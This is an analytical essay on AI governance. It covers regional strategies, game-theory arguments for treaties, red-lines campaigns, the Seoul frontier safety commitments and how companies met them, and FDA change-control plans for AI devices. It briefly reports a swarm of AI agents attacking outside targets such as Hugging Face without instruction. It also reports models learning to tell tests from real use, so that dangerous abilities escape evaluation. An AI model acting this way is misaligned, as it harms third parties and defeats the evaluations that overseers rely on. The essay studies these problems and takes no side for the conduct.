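The African Union's AI strategy may help African governments in global negotiations. Lillian Nalwoga, writing for the African digital policy organisation CIPESA, proposes that governments use it to form common negotiating positions. The Stimson Center (2026) considers global governance necessary for Africa but insufficient, because people experience AI's harms locally. It still sees a global role in sharing knowledge and regulating lethal autonomous weapons. Representation is therefore a reason to use regional rules to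 influence international agreements, as well as to replace them.

### When a state cannot enforce its own law

Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted bills with some of the most demanding duties on developers outside the EU, but none had become law by the end of July 2026. Passing them would be only a first step. SAIIA's *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* describes states that adopt data protection acts and AI strategies while foreign companies own the infrastructure and the models. It also describes a government department that used generative AI to draft its national AI policy and failed to verify the references. A report from Fudan University argues that infrastructure, skills and regulatory capacity limit which policies a government can choose, whatever its politics.

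This objection applies to both camps. A market-entry rule works only if losing the country's customers would hurt the developer, and a developer loses very little by leaving a small, poor market. Leicht's alternative also requires money, because a government must pay inspectors to supervise hospitals and banks and engineers to defend its networks.

Poorer states can make some use of the laws and powers they already have. Okolo and Raji report that about 38 African countries have data protection laws that cover automated processing, though they consider these laws too narrow to regulate AI. A ministry can also attach conditions to its own contracts. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose models, yet an interviewee there told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", partly because it affects who wins public contracts. Companies would probably defer less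 to a government with a small budget and a weaker civil service.

A country could also rely on a stronger regulator abroad. It could record serious AI incidents using the EU code's categories of harm and share the record with the AI Office, which can take action against the developer. However, the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda in such arrangements. If Kenya sent the AI Office evidence that a model had harmed people in Nairobi, for example, European officials would decide whether to pursue the case. The AI Office is also short of resources for its existing work.

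## The case for international agreement

A country that relies on officials in Brussels to act on its evidence has an obvious reason to want common rules between states, but the main argument for such rules also applies to rich countries with capable regulators. A government deciding alone mostly considers the harm to its own people, so it may choose weak safeguards even when every country would be better off if all chose strong ones.

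### A worked example

Suppose two countries each host a developer of frontier models. Safeguards would cost each country, say, $3 billion a year. Without them, a country's models would cause expected damage of $2 billion a year at home and $2 billion a year in the other country. Expected damage is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a small chance of a disaster can count as much as a minor harm that is certain to happen.

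In a simple example with two countries, each country's AI models cause 2 units of damage at home and 2 in the other country, and preventing that damage would cost its government 3. A government acting alone would spend 3 to save its own people 2, so neither government acts, and each country suffers 4 units of damage. If both had acted, each would have spent 3 and avoided 4.

| | Country B uses safeguards | Country B goes without |
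|---|---|---|
| **Country A uses safeguards** | A loses 3, B loses 3 | A loses 5, B loses 2 |
| **Country A goes without** | A loses 2, B loses 5 | A loses 4, B loses 4 |

Whatever A expects B to do, A loses 1 less by going without, and the same is true for B. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If safeguards cost each country 3 and prevent damage of 4, all of it at home, each country will adopt them whatever the other does, and neither needs a treaty. In general, an agreement of this kind changes what governments do only when safeguards cost more than the harm they prevent at home but less than the harm they prevent everywhere.

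When scan-reading software misses tumours or a program scores loan applicants unfairly, the harm falls mostly within one sector and one country. The harm can spread much further when a model helps someone engineer a virus or when AI agents spread across computer networks. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including the model-sharing company Hugging Face, without being asked to. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that the damage was minimal, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most of the victims would live outside the developer's country, and no medical or banking regulator would have authority over the developer. A rule about what companies may sell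 in Europe would not help much either if, as in July, the developer was still using the model internally.

Competition can make an agreement necessary even when no damage crosses a border. Suppose safeguards cost a country 3 units, of which 1 pays for testing and 2 is ground lost to a rival that skips it. Suppose also that the harm they prevent is 2 units, all of it at home. A country acting alone would lose 3 to avoid 2, so it declines. If both countries act, neither loses ground, and each spends 1 to avoid 2. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes American AI companies in a similar position, with leaders who increasingly expect to need a slowdown but can't slow down alone without losing ground to rivals.

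Signing an agreement doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. In the first example, a country that secretly drops its safeguards loses 2 a year instead of 3 for as long as its partner keeps its own. If the partner notices after a year and drops its safeguards too, the cheating country has gained 1 in that year, but every year afterwards it loses 1 more than if both had kept the agreement. If the partner never notices, the cheating country goes on gaining 1 a year.

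States therefore need a way to check on each other, which is difficult with AI. In a science brief on verification, the United Nations (2025) said that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own frontier models, and called computing power one of the most promising things to check instead. It is easier for an inspector to count chips in a data centre than to establish what a model would do if a terrorist asked it for help. The example supports an agreement that lets states check each other's compliance, and none of the four summits has produced one.

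### What the main advocates want

Since September 2025, campaigners, the UN Secretary-General, AI company staff and Amodei have called for states to co-operate on these risks. Only the campaigners want a general treaty on AI.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations support it. The organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, envisage a binding treaty, national laws to carry it out, and an independent body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to check compliance. Under the national laws, regulators would license advanced systems, require audits and punish violations.

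The organisers leave the list of prohibitions to scientists and diplomats but offer examples. Some fit the worked example well, such as a ban on AI systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation, but others, such as a ban on governments using AI to give citizens social scores, do not. Social scoring mostly harms a government's own people, and any country can ban it alone, as the EU has done. Spillover is therefore not a good reason for a treaty on social scoring, though there may be good human rights reasons for one.

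The organisers cite several older treaties to show that rivals can agree on binding limits. Their best example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. They also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. Another example, the 1997 landmine ban, went ahead without the largest military powers. An AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out most frontier developers.

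The campaign's timetable has slipped. The organisers hoped the New Delhi summit would endorse the first red lines, but it did not. They then wanted either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them by the end of 2026. In November a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, as reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). But that draft is about the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI, and the United States and the EU objected to it.

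UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for less than the campaigners. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 July 2026, he called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating risks. Without them, he warned, a "patchwork of incompatible rules" would raise costs and protect no one (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The only ban he sought in international law was on weapons that select and kill people without human control. Governments discussing such weapons in November agreed only to keep talking, according to the ABC News headline *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

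A British patient can benefit from a British medical rule whether or not Brazil has the same one, so the claim that a patchwork protects no one is overstated. Guterres also said that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account. In medicine, governments mostly did this through national regulators.

In November Guterres went further, urging states at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He did not say whether it should be binding. His term ends in December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue it, probably against American opposition. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that his government would not accept any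 "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

Staff at the leading AI companies made a more modest request in July 2026. In an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They fear that once AI systems do most AI research, progress may be too fast for people to understand or control the results, while competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported 1,224 signatures a day after the letter was published. He quotes an early count in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, though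 the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

The signatories did not ask for a treaty, a new national law or an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and "slightly vague", which probably helped attract so many names. The US government could meet much of the request by paying for research on how to monitor data centres. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a signatory, thought any later agreement could begin with just the United States and China.

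Amodei went further in September and called for a slowdown. Developers would first give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, a step Anthropic committed to taking on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to co-ordinate with authoritarian states, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei thinks that developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they used an extra year or two for safety research.

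Most of this would need national law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a wider duty to pace development. Amodei rejects a complete pause and wants the United States to co-operate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that this approach would preserve an American lead.

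Critics are similarly suspicious of Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants to slow. A leading company may well gain from a slowdown that keeps its rivals behind. This is a good reason for governments rather than companies to write the limits, but it doesn't show that the limits are unnecessary.

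### Why weak declarations have defenders

A voluntary declaration doesn't change the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, because each government still does better by ignoring it. Some shared risks work differently. Suppose one careless country is enough to cause a disaster in which each country loses 4, for example by letting terrorists use its models to make a pandemic virus. Country A gains by paying 3 for safeguards if country B has them too, but if B has none, A would pay 3 and suffer the disaster anyway. Neither country gains by cheating, but each must be confident that the other has acted, so credible information and regular contact may be enough without penalties.

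This version of the problem gives the best reason for valuing the summits, which have mainly produced information and contact. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that governments can use them to build a common understanding of the evidence, announce their own measures, and bring their national rules closer together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes steps from these modest beginnings to an international AI agency.

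1. National AI safety institutes test the newest frontier models.
2. The institutes share data and methods through their international network.
3. Governments use the summits to agree on safeguards, starting with the risk thresholds they promised in Seoul.
4. Monitors check whether companies follow them, at first simply by reading what the companies have published.
5. Inspectors begin trial audits of data centres.

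The agency would also help more countries to use frontier AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. Under Belfield's plan, only countries with certified rules could eventually import the most advanced chips, which would give governments a strong reason to take part. Under Amodei's plan, by contrast, China would co-operate on safety and still not get the chips. Belfield's plan depends on developers continuing to need enormous numbers of chips, and Belfield accepts that it would be much less attractive if they found another way to improve their models.

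Governments stalled at the third step, so a monitor would have no common standard to apply. Belfield expected a summit every 6 to 12 months, but the gaps have grown from 6 months to 9, then 12, and will reach 16 between New Delhi and Geneva. A permanent secretariat, which Belfield recommends, might have kept the work on thresholds going when France changed the agenda.

The comparison with nuclear energy supports voluntary texts less than it first appears to, because the IAEA had a binding founding treaty from the start. Its earliest safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and they became much stricter over the following decades. This history shows that states can extend a narrow binding agreement, which is different from turning a broad voluntary one into law. The ozone treaties are a closer parallel. In 1985 governments signed a convention that set no limits on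 harmful chemicals, and two years later they added limits in the Montreal Protocol. But the 1985 convention was also a treaty, and its members had agreed on a particular problem.

Shared evidence has lasted better than shared commitments. The Bletchley summit led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by experts from many countries, and a separate UN panel of 40 scientists presented its first report in July 2026. In the worked example, a government has reason to act alone if such work shows that its expected damage at home is 4 rather than 2. Governments can also ignore the evidence. According to Chatham House, the United States did not back the safety report.

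In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Csernatoni (2024) calls the summits "pageantry" that can hide the lack of enforceable rules, and argues that voluntary norms let companies choose which guidelines to follow. Whether companies kept the promises they made in Seoul is an empirical question. Csernatoni would keep the summits but wants them to be "launchpads" for binding agreements, as does Belfield. The two differ mainly on how long governments should keep investing in a declaration that has led to nothing.

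### Starting with smaller groups

Some supporters of international agreement would begin with fewer people or fewer subjects. Chatham House calls a global treaty "a distant dream" and recommends "splintering to scale", in which small meetings test solutions and governments then adopt the successful ones at larger gatherings. It hopes that states good at building consensus, such as Singapore, Brazil and Switzerland, will champion the results.

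In *Breaking Down AI Safety* (2025), Ho Ting (Bosco) Hung, a fellow at the Oxford China Policy Lab, proposes running broad and specialised talks in parallel. Large summits would keep their wide range of participants but divide into working groups, and separate conferences would cover narrower themes. Experts would start where consensus is easier and bring their conclusions back to the main forum. But the easier subjects may be the ones that least need an international agreement. For example, Hung suggests conferences on fair algorithms and on privacy in training data, both of which one country can largely regulate alone.

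In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a 2025 commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the most severe safety and security risks need their own talks, with technical and security experts. Adding these risks back to a crowded summit agenda would produce weak texts on every subject. Talks this narrow might also win American support, since they would affect only a few advanced models, not the whole economy. The United States, China and the United Kingdom all have far more computer systems to protect than any criminal group does, so they could start by sharing ways to stop criminals from taking over powerful models.

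Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet also suggest a separate track for frontier AI in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. If that fails, they would look to the 1955 Geneva conference on nuclear energy, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War shared civilian knowledge. They say the prospect of benefits brought rivals together and helped create a forum for discussing dangers. That approach conflicts with keeping safety separate from other issues. A separate track probably suits the few states that host frontier developers, which already have a lot at stake, while other countries may want access to the technology in return for their support.

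The theory behind these proposals comes largely from research on shared resources and climate change. Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied farmers, fishers and villagers who managed water, fish and forests together. Many avoided overuse without a central authority by making their own rules, watching each other and punishing cheats. Ostrom later argued that climate policy should likewise have many centres of governance, from cities to international bodies, each able to experiment without waiting for a global treaty. Local benefits help to make this work, since a city that cuts traffic gets cleaner air even if no other city follows.

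In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), Robert Keohane and David Victor described climate policy as a loose set of separate agreements. They argued that this could work better than one comprehensive treaty because governments with different interests could move at different speeds and revise each part as they learned more. They also proposed tests, such as coherence and accountability, for judging whether a particular set of agreements was adequate.

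When a small group of countries cuts its carbon emissions, it reduces the damage from climate change a little, even if other countries do nothing. For some AI risks, a small group acting alone may achieve almost nothing. Securing its own models may barely reduce the risk of a pandemic virus if a developer outside the group will help to design one. For such risks, the group can leave out most countries, but it needs every country with a developer capable of causing the disaster. Few countries have one at present, which is an argument for starting small, but the group would have to include both the United States and China.

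### The people outside the room

Small groups can also make worse decisions when they exclude countries that would be harmed. In the first worked example, suppose that half of the damage abroad falls on a third country that has no frontier developer. Each developer's country then causes damage of 2 at home, 1 to the other developer's country and 1 to the third country. If only the two developers' countries negotiate, each would pay 3 to avoid damage of 3, so neither gains from a deal. When the third country's losses are included, each set of safeguards prevents damage of 4 at a cost of 3, so it is worth adopting. If the third country joined the talks, it could pay part of that cost and still benefit.

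In practice, many countries have no place in such talks. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the UN's 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, were absent from seven major AI governance initiatives. Chatham House itself warns that smaller meetings could repeat these inequalities. The Toda Peace Institute objects to relying on a coalition of democracies and wants a General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI. That process would give the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting testing and reporting standards.

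At the Barbados summit, a small state tried to set the agenda itself. Participants urged support for keeping frontier models under human control and, in the final text, called for more investment in the Global South's AI capacity. But holding a summit does not give these countries the power to inspect data centres in California or Shenzhen.

Agreement is also difficult in a universal forum. In the November committee vote, only 43% of the countries that voted or abstained supported the draft, and the opponents included the country with the most powerful developers. A small group of developers' countries could instead negotiate the limits on frontier models, share their safety reports with other states and give those states a formal say in the standards. It would be hard to choose which other states to include. Exposure to cyberattacks depends on a country's networks, but nearly every country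 could claim a seat because a pandemic would reach it.

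## Whether summit commitments change what companies do

Companies will have to apply any limits on frontier models, whichever group of countries negotiates them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers made voluntary promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. No summit has produced anything more specific, and the promises came with a deadline, so they are the best available test of whether companies act on pledges that no court can enforce.

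### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed on the day the summit opened, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, along with France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now known as Z.ai. Four others joined later. The full text, which a policy archive reproduces as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to:

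- assess the severe risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, during training;
- set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
- describe the safeguards that would keep risks below the thresholds;
- refuse to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could do so;
- give staff clear responsibility for this work, and report publicly on it.

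Each company had to show how it was meeting these promises by publishing a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025.

The companies kept a good deal of freedom. Each sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". It may withhold some commercially sensitive details and may later change its approach if it publicly explains why. The text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it names no assessor and includes no penalty.

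### Who published a framework

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a non-profit that tests frontier models and helped develop the idea of such frameworks.

| What the company published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework for frontier AI | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
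| A related document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Researchers disagree about how many companies broke the promise. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, found that eight of the twenty had, including all three Chinese signatories. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, named only six. The two extra companies in the higher count are IBM and Samsung. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that IBM summarised its existing governance practices, while Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The companies had promised plans for severe risks from frontier models, so the count of eight fits the promise better.

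The total has hardly changed since the deadline. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) already reported a total of 12 in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine large developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu still had no published framework almost 16 months after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, never signed the summit commitments, but they joined a Chinese industry pledge in December 2024 to assess models before release (Zhang and colleagues).

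A published framework may also omit what the company promised to include. METR found that nine of the 12 frameworks contain capability thresholds and nine contain conditions for halting deployment, but only eight contain both. These are the two central parts of the Seoul promise, and by the end of 2025 at least as many companies had published no proper framework as had published both parts.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

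Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI compared the 12 frameworks with risk management in older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria in four groups that counted equally. For each criterion, a company scored 0% if its framework did not mention the practice and 100% if it described the practice in exemplary detail. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others checked every score.

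Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best-rated practice on every criterion from any of the 12 frameworks would score 54%, three times the median.

| Group of criteria | What the researchers looked for | Median | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find known and new dangers | 16% | 47% |
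| Risk analysis and evaluation | Limits on acceptable risk, and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who audits, what the public learns | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow well-tested methods from banks or airlines. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and few named an executive responsible for risk. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many defined their thresholds with words like "severe" without a measurable condition. A company with a threshold this vague can nearly always argue that its model has not reached it.

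Companies can remove more precise thresholds when they become inconvenient. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds, and its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded them in tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published the following month, omitted them. xAI also released Grok 4 without the usual report on its test results, although its framework had committed the company to sharing them.

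Low scores do not prove that a company is careless. The researchers used a deliberately demanding standard and graded documents rather than conduct, so a company that works carefully but commits to little in writing would score badly. SaferAI had also helped G42, which came third, write its framework. As Homewood and colleagues point out, outsiders and even many employees cannot tell whether a company follows its own framework. By May 2025, only Anthropic and G42 had promised to let an independent reviewer check.

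There is some evidence that frameworks affect companies' decisions. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached one of the danger thresholds in its framework, so it added the stronger protections the framework prescribed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

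Adding a safeguard burdens a company much less than stopping work does, and promises to stop have not held up well. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company cited collective action problems, the same reasoning as in the prisoner's dilemma. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause, and that some companies had made their pledges conditional on what competitors do.

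The companies can point to the clause in the Seoul text that lets their approaches evolve. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks makes no exception for competition, the main reason a company would be tempted to break it. There is reason to be wary of the Future of Life Institute's grades, which run from C+ to F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. The retreat is easier to verify, since companies publish their revisions. METR's *Published company policies*, for example, lists Anthropic's successive policy versions from September 2023 onwards.

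### The White House pledges of 2023

Companies had made similar promises to a single government before Seoul. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, from testing models for dangerous abilities to labelling AI-generated images. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the company itself had made public by the end of 2024. They disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, which the whole team then settled.

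The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, while Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but half of them made no models that generate either, and many passed for that reason. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to run it. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that is impossible with 11 zeros and no score above 67%.) Some companies may guard their weights well but say little about it because the details could help an attacker. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the low average of 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because rewards work only if people know about them.

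This 53% is not comparable with SaferAI's median of 18%, because Wang and colleagues gave full credit for a minimal step, whereas SaferAI measured how close a framework came to the standards of a nuclear plant. The gap therefore doesn't show that companies took the White House more seriously.

A more useful difference between the two sets of promises is how easy they are to check. One White House commitment was to "advancing privacy", and reasonable people could disagree about whether a company had done that. For the Seoul promise, anyone could check in February 2025 whether Mistral had published a framework. Within days of the deadline, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original 16 companies had failed to meet some part of their Seoul promise, according to a press release carried by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds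 AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Wang and colleagues recommend checkable commitments like this, with a public report due after about six months. However, Mistral still did not publish a framework after it was caught missing the deadline.

### What Seoul added

Some companies would have had safety frameworks without the summit commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released detailed policies before they signed, and Anthropic's first version came out before the Bletchley summit. The British government acknowledged this in its announcement by asking companies to publish frameworks "where they have not done so already".

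That leaves 13 of the original signatories. Seven of them went on to publish a framework, and six, counting IBM and Samsung, did not. Magic and NVIDIA, which signed later, also published frameworks, but among the companies that signed at the summit, at most seven frameworks can be attributed to it.

The timing suggests that the deadline had some effect. The seven frameworks appeared within about a year of the summit, and then the total stopped growing. They also came before the EU finished its code for general-purpose models and before California passed SB 53. But companies could already see European rules coming, and some may have copied their competitors. All 12 companies on METR's list are signatories, but signing may not be why they wrote frameworks, since a company that likes the idea of a framework is also more likely to sign a promise to write one.

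The seven frameworks that the Seoul summit may have prompted are weaker than the ones that already existed. They average 16% in SaferAI's scoring, compared with 29% for those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Similarly, in the White House study, companies that signed in the first round averaged 69% and those that signed in the second averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, voluntary promises mostly show which companies were willing to act, and lead the rest to make only a limited effort.

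These studies can't show whether the promises made any model safer. The clearest proof would be a company delaying or withholding a dangerous model because of a framework it had written for the Seoul summit. Claude Opus 4 comes close, but Anthropic had its framework before the summit.

### From pledge to law

Later regulation gives defenders of the summits better evidence. In July 2025 the EU published its code of practice, under which developers of models with systemic risk write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office. The code is voluntary, but developers that refuse to sign must show in another way that they meet the AI Act's binding duties. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has since 1 January 2026 required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will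 impose nearly the same duty from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat offences.

The central promise in a voluntary summit text therefore became an enforceable duty in California in just over 19 months. Some attendees in Seoul had expected this. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments would help lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation", and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

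Seoul's share of the credit is harder to determine. Zhang and colleagues write that company frameworks informed all three sets of rules, but legislators could have taken the idea directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. The EU had also finished negotiating the AI Act before the summit opened, so Seoul could have influenced only the details of the code. The summit's most likely contribution was getting most of the large Western developers to promise what three companies were already doing. Once Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had agreed to write frameworks, they could not easily argue that a law requiring frameworks was unworkable.

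The laws seem to have changed what companies do in ways that the pledge did not. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks or updated theirs as American and European deadlines approached. Mistral, which missed the Seoul deadline, has signed the EU code. In December 2025 Anthropic issued a separate framework for complying with the new laws, two months before it dropped the pause commitment from its voluntary one. Anthropic could rewrite the voluntary framework as it liked, but it can change the legal one only within limits set by a legislature.

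Those limits may turn out to be loose. SB 53 allows fines when a company breaks its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. A regulator will struggle to prove that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate". Legislators who copied the frameworks may also have copied their vagueness, and companies now have a legal reason to avoid promising anything too exact.

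### Shared science and safety institutes

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues published the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that began at Bletchley. More than 100 experts contributed. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India and the EU but not the United States, nominated members of its advisory panel. The independent writers have the final say over the content and recommend no policies. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind comment on drafts but need not act on the findings.

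One of those findings is that models have become better at telling a test from real use, which makes it easier for a dangerous ability to go unnoticed before release. A company could then faithfully follow its framework under the Seoul commitments, measure its model against a sensible threshold, and still release it without the stronger safeguards it should have triggered. A regulator that relies on the same tests would have the same problem.

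The network of AI safety institutes planned in Seoul gives governments a way to compare such tests. Its members have mostly dealt with companies at the national level. Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing information with the US government, in both cases because of agreements that let the American institute examine their models directly. Those agreements are also voluntary. Membership of the network gives an institute colleagues abroad who know how to test models, but it does not oblige any developer to provide access to one.

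## Medical devices: approving AI that changes after approval

A company that wants to sell diagnostic software in the United States must first satisfy the medical regulator, the FDA, whereas a frontier developer can refuse to be examined by a safety institute. Companies have sold AI devices in the United States since 1995, so medicine offers a long record of how a binding sector rule works.

### A fixed approval for a changing product

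The FDA reviews a particular version of a device. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through its "510(k)" pathway, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A product with no equivalent can take the De Novo pathway, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. Under all three pathways, the maker must generally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

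This works well enough for a hip implant, whose maker may not change the design for years. A company that makes AI to read medical scans will want to retrain it as new scans arrive, and the retrained model may make different mistakes from the one the FDA reviewed. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the harder case of an algorithm that keeps learning on its own, which could drift from the reviewed version without anyone deciding to change it.

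Requiring FDA review of every retraining would delay improvements, and some companies would leave a known weakness in place to avoid the paperwork. But if companies could retrain freely, the evidence behind the original clearance would soon apply only to an outdated version of the product.

### From discussion paper to statute

The American solution is the *predetermined change control plan*, a part of the application in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make later and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes how the idea became law.

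| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | The FDA publishes a discussion paper proposing the plans |
| January 2021 | An FDA action plan promises to develop the idea |
| December 2022 | Congress adds section 515C to the device statute |
| April 2023 | The FDA publishes draft guidance |
| December 2024 | The FDA publishes final guidance |
| August 2025 | The FDA reissues the guidance in its current version |

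The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes the same kind of plan.

Before issuing final guidance, the FDA put 18 questions to the public, held a workshop on AI in radiology, and asked a committee of patients how to make such devices trustworthy. It took five years and eight months to get from a discussion paper to that guidance, much longer than the EU needed to adopt its whole AI Act. The comparison makes the EU look faster than it has been, because the EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, while American device makers already use their plans. Still, the FDA's experience weakens the claim that sector regulators can act at once with the powers they have, since Congress had amended the law before the FDA finished even a draft.

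Under section 515C, a maker needs no new application for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The section is not limited to AI, and the FDA has drafted separate guidance for devices in general. Although the guidance on AI is soft law, an authorised plan is binding. A company that departs from its plan will generally be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

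A device maker writes its own plan, much as frontier developers write their safety frameworks, but generally needs the FDA's authorisation to change it.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part describes the planned changes. The FDA recommends limiting these to a few specific changes that the maker can test. A maker might plan to improve accuracy by retraining on more data of the same type, or to make the software work with another company's scanners. It might also improve results for a group of patients whom the original clearance covered but for whom the maker had little data. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

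The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether people or software will carry out the updates. The FDA will consider plans for fully automatic updates but suggests that the maker set clear limits on how much they can change the device.

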